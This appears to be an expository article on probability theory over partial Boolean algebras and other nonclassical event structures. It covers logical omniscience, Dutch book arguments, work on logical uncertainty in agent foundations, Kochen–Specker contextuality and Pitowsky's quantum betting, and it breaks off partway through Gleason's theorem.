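# Probability on partial Boolean algebras and other nonclassical event structures

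## What ordinary probability assumes about logic

Probability theory assigns events numbers from 0 to 1. An event is anything that can have a probability, such as a proposition, a set of possible worlds or the answer to a question. In the standard theory, events form a Boolean algebra, so "and", "or" and "not" apply to all of them and obey classical logic. Nonclassical event structures drop part of this assumption. Partial Boolean algebras, for example, come from quantum theory, where it may be possible to perform either of two measurements but not both together. In these algebras, "and" and "or" apply only to compatible pairs of events. Other proposals come from logic, statistics, philosophy and AI research. Many of them respond to the complaint that the standard theory cannot describe a person who has not yet worked out what follows from what.

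### Boolean algebras and the axioms

The toss of a coin gives a Boolean algebra of four events: heads, tails, the impossible event (written 0) and the certain event (written 1). "Not" swaps heads with tails and 0 with 1. "Heads and tails" is 0, and "heads or tails" is 1. Every combination of these events is also one of the four, and the combinations obey the familiar laws, for example that "x and (y or z)" is the same event as "(x and y) or (x and z)". If n yes-or-no questions are logically independent, they have 2^n complete sets of answers and generate an algebra of 2^(2^n) events, so four questions already yield 65,536 events.

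The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the axioms of finitely additive probability as three conditions on a function P that assigns numbers to sentences:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
- If logic rules out A and B being true together, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The second and third conditions depend on logic, because we can check whether a set of numbers satisfies them only if we know which sentences are tautologies and which pairs exclude each other.

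This is a strong requirement, because it forces logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability. Suppose A and B are logically equivalent. Then B and not-A exclude each other, and "B or not-A" is a tautology, so P(B) + P(not-A) = 1. But P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 as well, so P(A) = P(B). In the algebra, the two sentences are the same event. Since all tautologies are equivalent, "it is raining or it is not" is the same event as a tautology a thousand symbols long, and both have probability 1. By similar steps, if A entails B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B).

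Applied to credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, these results require logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and believing every consequence of what one believes. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, challenges this requirement with the example of a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and meets Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". The student becomes more confident as each of the four rows comes out true, but the axioms require certainty before the student draws the table. Pettigrew finds nothing irrational in the student's caution, which seems right.

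How far omniscience extends depends on the wording of the second axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions, which give probability 1 to the tautologies of propositional logic, to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The first does not require certainty about most of mathematics, because propositional logic treats a sentence like "this number is prime" as a single unit. Under the second, anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them. The third requires certainty of the theorems without that condition. Theorists who model events as sets of possible worlds are usually committed to the third version, since arithmetic is the same in every possible world.

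### Mersenne's number

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents n up to 257 for which he believed 2^n−1 to be prime. The list wrongly included 67 and 257 and omitted 61, 89 and 107 (Corry, *Hunting Prime Numbers*). 2^67−1 has 21 digits, so Mersenne had certainly not tested every entry.

Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that the number is composite without finding a factor, according to PrimePages' *193707721*, though Corry finds Lucas's own statements about it unclear and sometimes contradictory. On October 31, 1903, Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, to the American Mathematical Society. Cole is supposed to have said that the search took "three years of Sundays". The only source is Eric Temple Bell, whose stories historians tend to distrust, but nobody doubts that the search was long.

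Mersenne knew what a prime was and how to multiply, so he needed computation, not observation of the world, to find out whether 2^67−1 is prime. Yet once the axioms cover arithmetic, they fix his credence that it is prime at 0. Taken by itself, the sentence "2^67−1 is prime" generates a four-element algebra like the coin's. Adding arithmetic collapses the algebra to two elements, because "prime" becomes the impossible event and "composite" the certain one.

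The problem doesn't depend on Mersenne's having been mistaken, because a more careful reasoner also breaks the axioms. Suppose she knows that primes thin out as numbers grow, and that near 2^67 only about one number in 46 is prime. She starts with a credence of about 0.02 that 2^67 − 1 is prime. She then tries every prime up to a hundred million as a divisor, finds that none works, and raises her credence somewhat. Both steps are sensible, but both break the axioms, and by that standard she does no better than someone who picked 0.7 at random. The theory also can't describe what she learns from Cole. The usual rule for learning is conditioning, which discards the possibilities that new evidence excludes and rescales the rest. The result of Cole's multiplication already had probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing.

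The gap also affects empirical beliefs. Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty* that a Bayesian who weighs evidence for a hypothesis needs the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, and so must know what the hypothesis implies. For example, a physicist who cannot solve her equations does not know how strongly a measurement supports them.

### The betting argument

The standard defence of the axioms, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, treats credences as prices. Someone with credence 0.6 in A regards 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. A sure loss, or Dutch book, is a set of accepted bets that together lose money whatever happens. Credences are coherent if they allow no sure loss.

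Suppose a bettor pays 0.60 for a ticket on A and 0.60 for a ticket on not-A, spending 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so she loses 0.20 whether A is true or false. If she had valued each ticket at 0.40, a bookmaker could have bought both from her for 0.80 and collected 1, and she would again lose 0.20. Every violation of the three axioms allows a sure loss of this kind. Conversely, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that prices that obey the axioms expose nobody to a sure loss from finitely many bets, given a suitable match between the axioms and the meaning of "sure".

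The argument also applies to entailment. Let A be "2^67−1 is prime" and B be "2^66 × (2^67−1) is perfect", meaning that it equals the sum of its proper divisors. Euclid proved that A entails B. A bettor who doesn't know the theorem might have credence 0.9 in A and only 0.5 in B. She buys a ticket on A for 0.90 and sells a ticket on B for 0.50.

| What is true | Ticket on A, bought | Ticket on B, sold | Total |
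|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| B only | −0.90 | −0.50 | −1.40 |
| Neither | −0.90 | +0.50 | −0.40 |
| A only | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.60 |

Euclid's theorem rules out the last row, so she loses at least 0.40. A bookmaker who knows the theorem can plan the trade without knowing whether 2^67−1 is prime. One who doesn't know it can't rule out losing 0.60 in the last row, so for that bookmaker the trade is an ordinary gamble.

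The argument's force depends on what "sure" loss means. If it means foreseeable, a person can give positive credence to a necessary falsehood and face no sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. If it means that some procedure can always detect the loss, the argument no longer supports certainty in all logical truths, because no procedure decides in general which sentences are logical truths. If it means logically necessary, the argument does support logical omniscience, but it relies on losses that perhaps nobody alive could arrange. The philosophers Kennedy and Chihara pointed out in 1979 that even someone forced to post prices may be safe if exploiting them would take very complicated logic. The argument also creates a perverse incentive. A person who knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which, suffers a sure loss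 by posting the honest price of 0.5 and may escape it by bluffing 0 or 1.

In 1967 Ian Hacking drew the general lesson that the betting argument, which compares choices across a set of worlds, requires logical omniscience only if every world in the set is logically possible. Pettigrew develops the idea by using the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out instead. Ramsey and de Finetti defended the axioms by appealing to money, and Pettigrew applies the same treatment to a second defence, which appeals to the accuracy of credences. On this view the bettor who has not read Euclid is not irrational, because she still admits an "A only" world. That seems right, but anyone who has read Euclid can still take 0.40 from her.

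### The problem in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, who study what reliable reasoning and decision-making would mean for an artificial agent, took up the problem because every real agent is in Mersenne's position. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a black box containing an elaborate machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability can represent doubt about which machine is in the box, but not the doubt of a reasoner who knows exactly which machine is there and still cannot tell where the ball will emerge. An agent faces this situation whenever it considers the effects of running a program or the consequences of a plan, so Soares and Fallenstein concluded that nobody could justify trust in a highly capable agent without a better account of such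 reasoning. In the abstract of their 2015 report *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*, published in *New report* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, they wrote that no satisfactory theory existed.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) connect the difficulty to size. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it might know the correct physics and the exact starting conditions and still infer their consequences only roughly. More computing power would not remove the difficulty entirely, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory such as arithmetic. If the agent instead starts with inconsistent probabilities and conditions on each theorem as it is proved, Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs swing wildly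 and never settle on reasonable estimates.

They see more promise in weakening the definition of a sure loss so that only bets based on quickly computable parts of logic count. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues had already used this idea to build a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement of a formal language and refines them over time. But its guarantees concern the long run, which is not enough for an agent that must act after ten seconds of thought.

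### Three repairs and four tests

One way to repair the standard theory is to restrict which events can be combined. Partial Boolean algebras do this for incompatible measurements, and Haim Gaifman's proposal does something comparable for sentences by counting only the proofs available to a reasoner. A partial Boolean algebra only partly relaxes the standard theory's logical assumptions, because classical logic still holds in full within each set of compatible events.

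A second repair replaces the single number with a range. Belief functions, which measure how much evidence supports an event, and credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, both do this. A range represents limited evidence well, but it does not remove logical omniscience by itself. If every distribution in a credal set obeys the axioms, they all give a theorem probability 1, so the theorem's range contains only that value.

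The third repair keeps single numbers and admits impossible worlds, in which some law of logic fails. A reasoner can then hold her credence of 0.02 that 2^67−1 is prime by giving a total weight of 0.02 to worlds where it is prime. The risk is admitting too many impossible worlds. Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent who assigns probability 1 to short contradictions is hardly treating sentences as logical sentences. They suggest admitting only assignments of truth values that look consistent so far and discarding each one when a contradiction turns up. Work on coherence under limited computation bears on all three repairs, since it changes the power of the imagined bookmaker.

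Four tests help to compare the results, and ordinary probability gives a baseline for each.

1. *Does the model represent ignorance of consequences without permitting everything?* Ordinary probability represents none. A theory that accepted any numbers whatever would represent all of it and give no guidance.
2. *Does it guide bets safely?* Ordinary probability excludes every sure loss, but only for someone able to follow its axioms. A weaker model has to specify which losses it excludes, and against which opponents.
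3. *Does it give a rule for how thinking changes belief?* Conditioning covers observation. For a proof or a long division, ordinary probability has no rule, since their results were certain from the start.
4. *What does it cost to compute?* An unrestricted distribution over the answers to 30 independent yes-or-no questions needs more than a billion numbers, and for arithmetic no program can supply consistent probabilities at any price.

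## Partial Boolean algebras and the probabilities defined on them

In 1967 the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker used partial Boolean algebras to ask whether quantum measurements reveal values that a system already had. They included questions about incompatible measurements, such as those of a particle's exact position and exact momentum, in a single theory, but did not assume that any two questions can be joined by "and".

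### Kochen and Specker's definition

A partial Boolean algebra consists of the following:

- a set of events, including the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1;
- a compatibility relation between events, which is symmetric and holds between each event and itself;
- an operation "not" that applies to every event, and operations "and" and "or" that apply only to compatible pairs;
- a rule that any set of pairwise compatible events lies inside a larger set of pairwise compatible events, which forms a Boolean algebra under these operations.

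The Boolean algebras inside the structure are its contexts. If all pairs are compatible, the whole structure is an ordinary Boolean algebra.

In the quantum case, a vector describes the system, and each yes-or-no question corresponds to a line, plane or larger subspace through the origin. The projector onto that subspace sends each vector to the nearest vector in the subspace. Two questions with projectors P and Q are compatible if PQ = QP. "P and Q" then has the projector PQ, "P or Q" has P + Q − PQ, and "not P" has 1 − P.

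Compatibility need not be transitive. Suppose five distinct lines in three-dimensional space are such that c, a₁ and b₁ are mutually perpendicular, and so are c, a₂ and b₂. Each triple generates a context of eight events. The two contexts share 0, c, not-c and 1, so there are twelve events in all. Both a₁ and a₂ are compatible with c, but not with each other.

The rule about pairwise compatible events means that if any two of three questions can be asked together, all three can be asked together. Specker regarded this as the fundamental theorem of quantum mechanics, according to a remark that Abramsky and Barbosa (2021) quote in *The logic of contextuality*. The rule holds for projectors because commuting is a relation between two operators at a time. It may fail in other structures, and *The extension problem for partial Boolean structures in Quantum Mechanics* (2010) uses a more general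 definition that omits it.

### The lattice of Birkhoff and von Neumann

Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a different logic for the same projectors in 1936. In their lattice, "and" and "or" apply to every pair. "x and y" is the intersection of the two subspaces, and "x or y" is the smallest subspace that contains them both.

The distributive law fails if "and" and "or" are defined for every pair of subspaces. Let y and z be perpendicular lines in a plane, and let x be the diagonal between them. "y or z" is the whole plane, so "x and (y or z)" is x. But x meets each of the other lines only at the origin, so "(x and y) or (x and z)" is 0. In the partial Boolean algebra, "x and (y or z)" is still x, because every event is compatible with the certain event. But "x and y" is undefined, so "(x and y) or (x and z)" has no value that could differ from x.

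Dawar and Shah (2026) note in *Complexity of Satisfiability in Kochen-Specker Partial Boolean Algebras* that the lattice's total operations arguably lack a physical interpretation. A partial Boolean algebra also seems to be the better model of a reasoner, since it assigns no truth value to combinations that nobody could check.

### States

A state assigns each event x a number ν(x) from 0 to 1, subject to three conditions:

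- ν(0) = 0.
- ν(not-x) = 1 − ν(x) for every x.
- ν(x or y) + ν(x and y) = ν(x) + ν(y) whenever x and y are compatible.

Within a single context, these conditions are the ordinary rules of finitely additive probability, so a state defines an ordinary probability on each context. An event that belongs to more than one context has the same probability in all of them, because the state assigns one number to each event, regardless of which other events are considered with it.

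Conversely, suppose each context has its own ordinary probability and these probabilities agree wherever contexts overlap. Every event x lies in some context, since 0, x, not-x and 1 form a Boolean algebra, so we can give x the probability it has in any context that contains it. The third condition holds because it involves only compatible pairs, and each such pair lies in a context where the condition already holds. A state is therefore equivalent to a family of ordinary probabilities, one for each context, that agree on overlaps. Physicists call this agreement no-disturbance, or no-signalling when the measurements take place far apart.

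Two incompatible measurements can share an outcome, represented by the same projector, and it matters that this outcome counts as one event. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Event-based quantum contextuality theory* that a theory that labels outcomes by the measurement performed may treat it as two unrelated events and give them different probabilities.

Many states come from quantum theory. If a unit vector describes the system, the probability of "yes" is the squared length of that vector's projection onto the relevant subspace. Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that in three or more dimensions the algebra of all projectors has only the states of quantum theory, though smaller algebras can have others.

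### Four questions in a ring

Let A, B, C and D be yes-or-no questions that are compatible only in the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA. Each pair generates a context of 16 events. Neighbouring contexts share the four events generated by their common question, and opposite contexts share only 0 and 1, so the partial Boolean algebra has 50 events. Four independent questions in a Boolean algebra would generate 65,536.

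Now consider this state:

| Pair | Both yes | Both no | First yes, second no | First no, second yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| D, A | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row is an ordinary probability distribution. Each question appears in two rows, and "yes" has probability 1/2 in both. The rows therefore agree where they overlap, so they define a state. In this state, A=B, B=C, C=D and D≠A are all certain.

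Ellingsen (2026), in *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory*, presents the same state, with different labels, as a game with envelopes. Suppose Alice has envelopes A and C and Bob has B and D, each containing an answer. In every round each player opens one envelope, and over many rounds their records match the table. If a referee had filled all four envelopes before the players chose, a "yes" in A would require "yes" in B, C and D, which would then require "no" in A. Starting with "no" in A leads to the same kind of contradiction. Since no way of filling the envelopes works, no joint distribution over the four answers exists. Physicists know this example as the Popescu–Rohrlich box.

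A counting argument shows how far the state is from any joint distribution. Around the ring from A through B, C and D and back to A, the answer must change an even number of times, because it ends where it began. The four statements together require exactly one change, so at most three of them can be true. A joint distribution is a weighted average over the 16 complete sets of answers, so it gives the four statements probabilities that add up to at most 3, whereas in this state they add up to 4.

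Quantum theory allows a total above 3 but below 4. If we write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, then A, B, C and D become operators that preserve the length of vectors. Two answers agree with probability (1 + the average of their product)/2, so the total for the four statements is 2 + S/2, where S is the average of AB + BC + CD − DA, which equals B(A + C) + D(C − A). If a vector ψ of length 1 describes the system, then S is at most the length of (A + C)ψ plus the length of (C − A)ψ. The squares of those lengths add up to 4 by the parallelogram law, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The total is therefore at most 2 + √2, or about 3.41, and suitable measurements on two entangled particles reach this limit. Boris Tsirelson found it in 1980, and a polynomial-time test based on sums of squares gives the same number.

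A state is contextual if it does not come from a joint distribution. The four-question state is an extreme case. Ellingsen gives a milder one, in which one of the four statements has probability 1 and the other three have probability 3/4. These probabilities add up to 3.25, which is too high for a joint distribution but within the quantum limit.

In logical contextuality, which lies between these cases, some outcome has positive probability but belongs to no complete set of answers that the state allows. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Logical Formalism of Hardy-type Paradox*, proved that finite quantum experiments with ideal measurements have this property exactly when they produce a Hardy-type paradox, in which several events have probability 1, one more has positive probability, and classical logic rules out all of them occurring together. In the physicist Lucien Hardy's original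 example, the extra event has a probability of at most about 9%. In the four-question state, its probability is 100%, because D≠A is as certain as the three statements that contradict it.

Contextual states cannot arise on a Boolean algebra. Marshall Stone proved that every Boolean algebra is an algebra of sets, and Ellingsen explains that the points of those sets are complete assignments of truth values. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" therefore imply a sample space of such assignments. Allowing contextual states requires changing the structure of the events, because relaxing only the axioms of probability leaves this sample space in place.

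The four-question state is an odd set of beliefs, but not obviously irrational for someone who can never ask A and C together. Whether a bookmaker can exploit those beliefs depends on how the bets are settled.

### The Kochen–Specker theorem

A truth assignment gives every event the value 0 or 1 and respects "not", "and" and "or" within every context. The four-question algebra has 16 truth assignments, one for each complete set of answers, although the state above fits none of them. Kochen and Specker proved that some quantum algebras have no truth assignments.

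Their proof used 117 vectors in three dimensions. Cabello, Estebaranz and García-Alcaine (1996), in *Bell-Kochen-Specker theorem*, found a much shorter one with 18 vectors in four dimensions. Each vector stands for the question whose projector maps onto its line. Four mutually perpendicular vectors stand for four mutually exclusive questions that cover every possibility, so a truth assignment must answer "yes" to exactly one of them. The 18 vectors form nine such sets:

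| Set | Vectors |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0,0,1), (0,0,1,0), (1,1,0,0), (1,−1,0,0) |
| 2 | (0,0,0,1), (0,1,0,0), (1,0,1,0), (1,0,−1,0) |
| 3 | (1,−1,1,−1), (1,−1,−1,1), (1,1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) |
| 4 | (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,1,1), (1,0,−1,0), (0,1,0,−1) |
| 5 | (0,0,1,0), (0,1,0,0), (1,0,0,1), (1,0,0,−1) |
| 6 | (1,−1,−1,1), (1,1,1,1), (1,0,0,−1), (0,1,−1,0) |
| 7 | (1,1,−1,1), (1,1,1,−1), (1,−1,0,0), (0,0,1,1) |
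| 8 | (1,1,−1,1), (−1,1,1,1), (1,0,1,0), (0,1,0,−1) |
| 9 | (1,1,1,−1), (−1,1,1,1), (1,0,0,1), (0,1,−1,0) |

If a truth assignment existed, each of the nine sets in the table would contain exactly one "yes", for a total of 9. But every vector appears in exactly two sets, so each "yes" would be counted twice and the total would be even. Since 9 is odd, no truth assignment exists.

The 18 vectors can be assigned probabilities even though they cannot be consistently assigned truth values. If each vector has probability 1/4, the probabilities in every set add up to 1, and a quantum state gives these probabilities.

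Abramsky and Barbosa restate the theorem without mentioning truth assignments. They take a partial Boolean algebra, declare further pairs of events compatible, and add only the combinations and equations that then follow. Making every pair compatible produces a Boolean algebra. For the four questions, this is the full algebra of 65,536 events, and for the 18 vectors it is an algebra with a single element, in which 0 = 1.

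We can follow the collapse using "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Exactly one of the four events in each set occurs, so their "exclusive or" is 1. Once all events are compatible, we can also combine the nine sets. The result is 1 because nine is odd, but it is also 0 because each vector's event appears twice and cancels itself. So 1 = 0, and every other event equals them. In general, Abramsky and Barbosa prove that a partial Boolean algebra has no truth assignment exactly when making all its events compatible forces 1 = 0.

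The collapse is worse than the one for Mersenne's number, where arithmetic leaves two events with probabilities 0 and 1. An algebra in which 0 = 1 has no states, because its only event would need both probabilities at once. The construction also defines contextuality. A state is noncontextual exactly when it extends to the algebra obtained by making every pair of events compatible, so every state on the 18-vector algebra is contextual.

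Events can have a truth assignment and still be nonclassical. *The logical structure of contextuality and nonclassicality* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with vectors like the 18 above, places them in a space with one more dimension, and adds a vector along the new direction. Answering "yes" to the new vector and "no" to all the old ones gives a truth assignment, which is also a noncontextual quantum state. But a Boolean algebra containing these events would also need an assignment that answers "no" to the new vector, and the parity argument excludes that. The events are therefore nonclassical even when the probabilities on them are noncontextual.

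The same paper shows that the choice of vectors matters less than the algebra they generate. At least 18 vectors are needed to rule out assignments by perpendicularity alone, but 12 less specific yes-or-no questions generate the same algebra.

Partial Boolean algebras also arise outside quantum physics. *Quantum uncertainty in a macroscopic domain* (2026) proves that every one of them is isomorphic to the "core" of a consistent theory in classical propositional logic. The core consists of the equivalence classes of the formulas the theory starts from, and these need not form a Boolean algebra even though the equivalence classes of all its formulas do. But the 18-vector algebra has no truth assignment, so "and" and "or" in the corresponding core cannot always be the classical theory's own connectives.

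### Exclusive events and chains of implication

The general definition still permits algebras in which implication is not transitive. An event a implies an event b if the two are compatible and "a and b" equals a. In the four-question algebra, "A and B" implies B, and B implies "B or C". But "A and B" does not imply "B or C", because the two events belong to different contexts and are not compatible.

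Abramsky and Barbosa proposed the logical exclusivity principle to exclude such cases. They call events a and b exclusive if a implies some event c and b implies not-c. The principle requires exclusive events to be compatible. The four-question algebra violates it because "A and B" and "C and not-B" are exclusive, since the first implies B and the second implies not-B, but they are not compatible.

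The principle is equivalent to transitivity of implication. Suppose the principle holds, and suppose a implies b and b implies c. Then not-c implies not-b, so a and not-c are exclusive and therefore compatible. So a, b and c are pairwise compatible and lie in one context, where a implies c by classical logic. Conversely, suppose implication is transitive, and suppose a implies c and b implies not-c. Then c implies not-b, so a implies not-b. Therefore a is compatible with not-b, and hence with b.

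All algebras of quantum projectors satisfy the principle, so a quantum version of the four questions contains extra events, such as "(A and B) or (C and not-B)". An experimenter can test this event by asking B first, then A if the answer is "yes" or C if it is "no".

Under the probabilistic exclusivity principle, the probabilities of any set of pairwise exclusive events add up to at most 1. This always holds in ordinary probability, but it can fail when the events come from different contexts. If the logical exclusivity principle holds, pairwise exclusive events are pairwise compatible, so they share a context and their probabilities add up to at most 1.

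One copy of the four-question state satisfies the probabilistic principle, but two independent copies violate it, as Tobias Fritz and colleagues found in 2013. Let A′, B′, C′ and D′ be the questions in the second copy, and consider five events:

| Event | Answers in the first copy | Answers in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B no, C no | B′ no, C′ no |
| 2 | B yes, C yes | A′ yes, D′ no |
| 3 | C no, D no | A′ yes, B′ yes |
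| 4 | A yes, B yes | A′ no, D′ yes |
| 5 | A no, D yes | C′ yes, D′ yes |

Any two of these events include opposite answers to the same question, as events 1 and 3 do for B′. Each event has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the five probabilities add up to 5/4. The principle therefore rules out a world that contains independent copies of the four-question state. It still does not single out quantum theory, because it allows other states that quantum theory cannot produce.

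Abramsky and Barbosa conjectured the converse, that an algebra satisfies the logical principle if all its states satisfy the probabilistic one. They also noted that some algebras satisfy the logical principle but have no states.

Much of the later theory assumes logical exclusivity because it makes finite algebras easier to describe. An atom is a nonzero event implied only by 0 and itself. In *Atom graph, partial Boolean algebra and quantum contextuality*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that the graph joining compatible atoms determines a finite algebra with logical exclusivity. A state then assigns each atom a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 within every maximal set of mutually compatible atoms.

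According to *Classically Realizable Incompatibility* (2026), every graph that records only which measurement outcomes exclude one another generates a partial Boolean algebra that fits inside a Boolean algebra. Such a graph therefore cannot produce the Kochen–Specker collapse without further information about which events are the same.

### What it costs, and what it leaves out

Specifying a state can take far fewer numbers than specifying a joint distribution. If thirty yes-no questions are arranged in a ring and each is compatible only with its two neighbours, a state is given by four probabilities for each of the 30 neighbouring pairs, or 120 numbers in all. A joint distribution over all thirty questions has more than a billion. Checking that the 120 numbers form a state takes only addition and comparison.

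Logical reasoning, however, becomes no easier. Dawar and Shah studied satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of events for a formula's variables makes it true, provided that every "and" and "or" in it joins compatible events. If the events may come from any partial Boolean algebra in which 0 and 1 differ, the problem is NP-complete, like its classical version. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The result also settled a question that Kochen and Specker had left open, whether any algorithm could solve the problem.

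The problem appears to be harder for quantum algebras. In any fixed real dimension above two or complex dimension above three, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. No algorithm solves the problem if the dimension may be any finite number.

Part of Dawar and Shah's proof also shows why partial Boolean algebras help a bounded reasoner so little. The proof takes a classical formula and adds a tautology that mentions every pair of its variables. The tautology doesn't restrict the truth values, but it forces all the variables to be compatible, which puts them in one context. The resulting problem is as hard as the original classical one.

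The reasoner is still logically omniscient within a context. Van den Berg and Heunen (2010) observe in *Noncommutativity as a colimit* that the smallest context containing a set of pairwise compatible events also contains the value of every Boolean expression in those events, however long. If p and q are compatible, Peirce's law therefore has probability 1 in every state, so Pettigrew's student must still be certain of it.

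The definition also doesn't fit every limit on what a reasoner can consider at once. Someone who can hold any two of three questions in memory, but not all three, violates the rule about pairwise compatible events. The more general definition without that rule could describe this person, but it would still imply that she is logically omniscient about each pair.

Mersenne was uncertain because he lacked a calculation. His question was compatible with everything else he knew about arithmetic, so incompatibility is also the wrong description of his position. A model of his uncertainty has to limit the steps of reasoning inside a context, as Gaifman's proposal does.

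## Betting on questions that are never settled together

In the four-question state, A=B, B=C, C=D and D≠A are all certain, although at most three of them can be true together. If all four bets are settled, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone with these credences. If only one compatible pair of questions is answered and the bookmaker returns the stakes on the other bets, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit.

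### When every bet pays out

Suppose an agent is certain of all four statements, so she pays 1 for a ticket on each and spends 4 in total. A referee then reveals the answers to A, B, C and D. The answer changes an even number of times around the ring, so either three tickets pay or one does. She loses 1 for eight of the 16 complete sets of answers and 3 for the other eight.

Her guaranteed loss is smaller when the conflict is weaker. In Ellingsen's milder example, the four prices add up to 3.25, so she loses at least 0.25. If they add up to the quantum limit of 2 + √2, she loses at least 0.41.

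A state that comes from a joint distribution allows no sure loss, because its prices obey the ordinary axioms. De Finetti showed that the converse holds for finitely many events. Each complete set of answers corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the events, written as 0 or 1. The prices that come from joint distributions fill the solid whose corners are these points. If the agent's prices lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, and the equation of that surface gives stakes that lose money whatever the answers are. So when every bet is settled, the contextual states are exactly the ones that allow a sure loss.

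Steeger and Teh (2018), in *Two Forms of Inconsistency in Quantum Foundations*, rank contextual states by how badly they fail. The four-question state is in the strongest class, where events of probability 0 cover every possibility. The agent would therefore give away tickets on A≠B, B≠C, C≠D and D=A for nothing, even though at least one of the tickets must pay out. In Hardy's example, events of probability 0 cover an event of positive probability, but not every possibility.

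### Pitowsky's quantum gambles

Pitowsky, in *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements*, treats quantum probability as a theory of rational betting. His gambles have four stages:

1. Someone prepares a physical system by a method that everybody knows.
2. The bookmaker announces a finite set of incompatible measurements, and the agent bets on the possible outcomes of each.
3. The bookmaker chooses one measurement and returns the money staked on all the others.
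4. Someone performs the chosen measurement, and the remaining bets pay out.

Each measurement is a context. The agent does not need to know any quantum theory, but she knows which outcomes are possible and which events the measurements share.

Suppose she again stakes 1 on each of the four statements. If the bookmaker chooses the pair D and A, she gets 3 back, and her ticket on D≠A pays 1 if the system behaves as the state predicts. She breaks even, as she would with any other pair. With the refund, the bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss when her prices come from a state. He would need bets on which she loses whatever the outcome of the measurement he chooses. But a state is an ordinary probability inside each context, so her expected gain on the bets there is zero, and there is at least one outcome on which she does not lose. Wroński and Godziszewski (2016), in *Dutch Books and nonclassical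 probability spaces*, draw the same conclusion for probabilities on quantum lattices.

The refund is reasonable because nobody can settle the other bets. Leifer (2013), in *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule*, illustrates this with the physicist John Wheeler's version of twenty questions, in which the guests do not agree on a word beforehand and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. Someone might bet that the fifth guest is thinking of a dove. If the questioner asks "Is it white?" and the guest answers "yes" and then disappears forever, no later answer can show whether it was a dove, so the bookmaker has to return the stake.

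Quantum theory does not allow the four-question state, but Pitowsky describes a three-particle gamble that it does allow and that has the same conflict. The agent can ask either A₁ or A₂ of the first particle, B₁ or B₂ of the second, and C₁ or C₂ of the third, but never both questions of the same particle. After a suitable preparation, the agent is certain that A₁, B₁ and C₁ would get an even number of "yes" answers, and that each of the triples A₁B₂C₂, A₂B₁C₂ and A₂B₂C₁ would get an odd number. Every question appears in two triples, so a complete set of six answers would give an even total of "yes" answers across the four triples, while the four statements require an odd total. At most three of the statements could therefore be true together, although the agent is certain that each would prove true if tested.

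### The rules of betting and Gleason's theorem

Pitowsky's Rule 1 requires the numbers an agent assigns to events to form an ordinary probability within each measurement. This rule follows from the usual betting argument, because the bookmaker might choose any of the measurements. Rule 2 requires an event that belongs to two measurements to have the same probability in both. An assignment that satisfies both rules is a state.

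Together the rules can restrict events that no measurement contains jointly. One of Pitowsky's gambles has seven measurements with three outcomes each:

- E₁, E₂, F₂
- E₁, E₃, F₃
- E₂, E₄, E₆
- E₃, E₅, E₇
- E₆, E₇, F
- E₄, E₈, F₄
- E₅, E₈, F₅

E₁ excludes both E₂ and E₃, and E₈ excludes both E₄ and E₅. The probabilities in each of these four pairs sum to at most 1, so 2[p(E₁) + p(E₈)] + p(E₂) + p(E₃) + p(E₄) + p(E₅) ≤ 4. By the third and fourth measurements, the last four terms sum to 2 − p(E₆) − p(E₇), which is at least 1 because E₆ and E₇ exclude each other. So p(E₁) + p(E₈) is at most 3/2. An agent who is certain of E₁ can therefore give E₈ a probability of at most 1/2, even though no measurement includes both events. For the vectors that Pitowsky uses to realise the gamble, quantum theory gives E₈ a probability of 1/10.

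With enough measurements, the rules yield the quantum probabilities exactly. This is the content of Gleason's theorem. Take a real or complex vector space of finite dimension n ≥ 3, and let p assign every line through the origin a nonnegative number, so that p(H₁) + … + p(Hₙ) = 1 for any n mutually perpendicular lines. Then there is an operator W such that

p(H) = tr(W P_H) for every line H,

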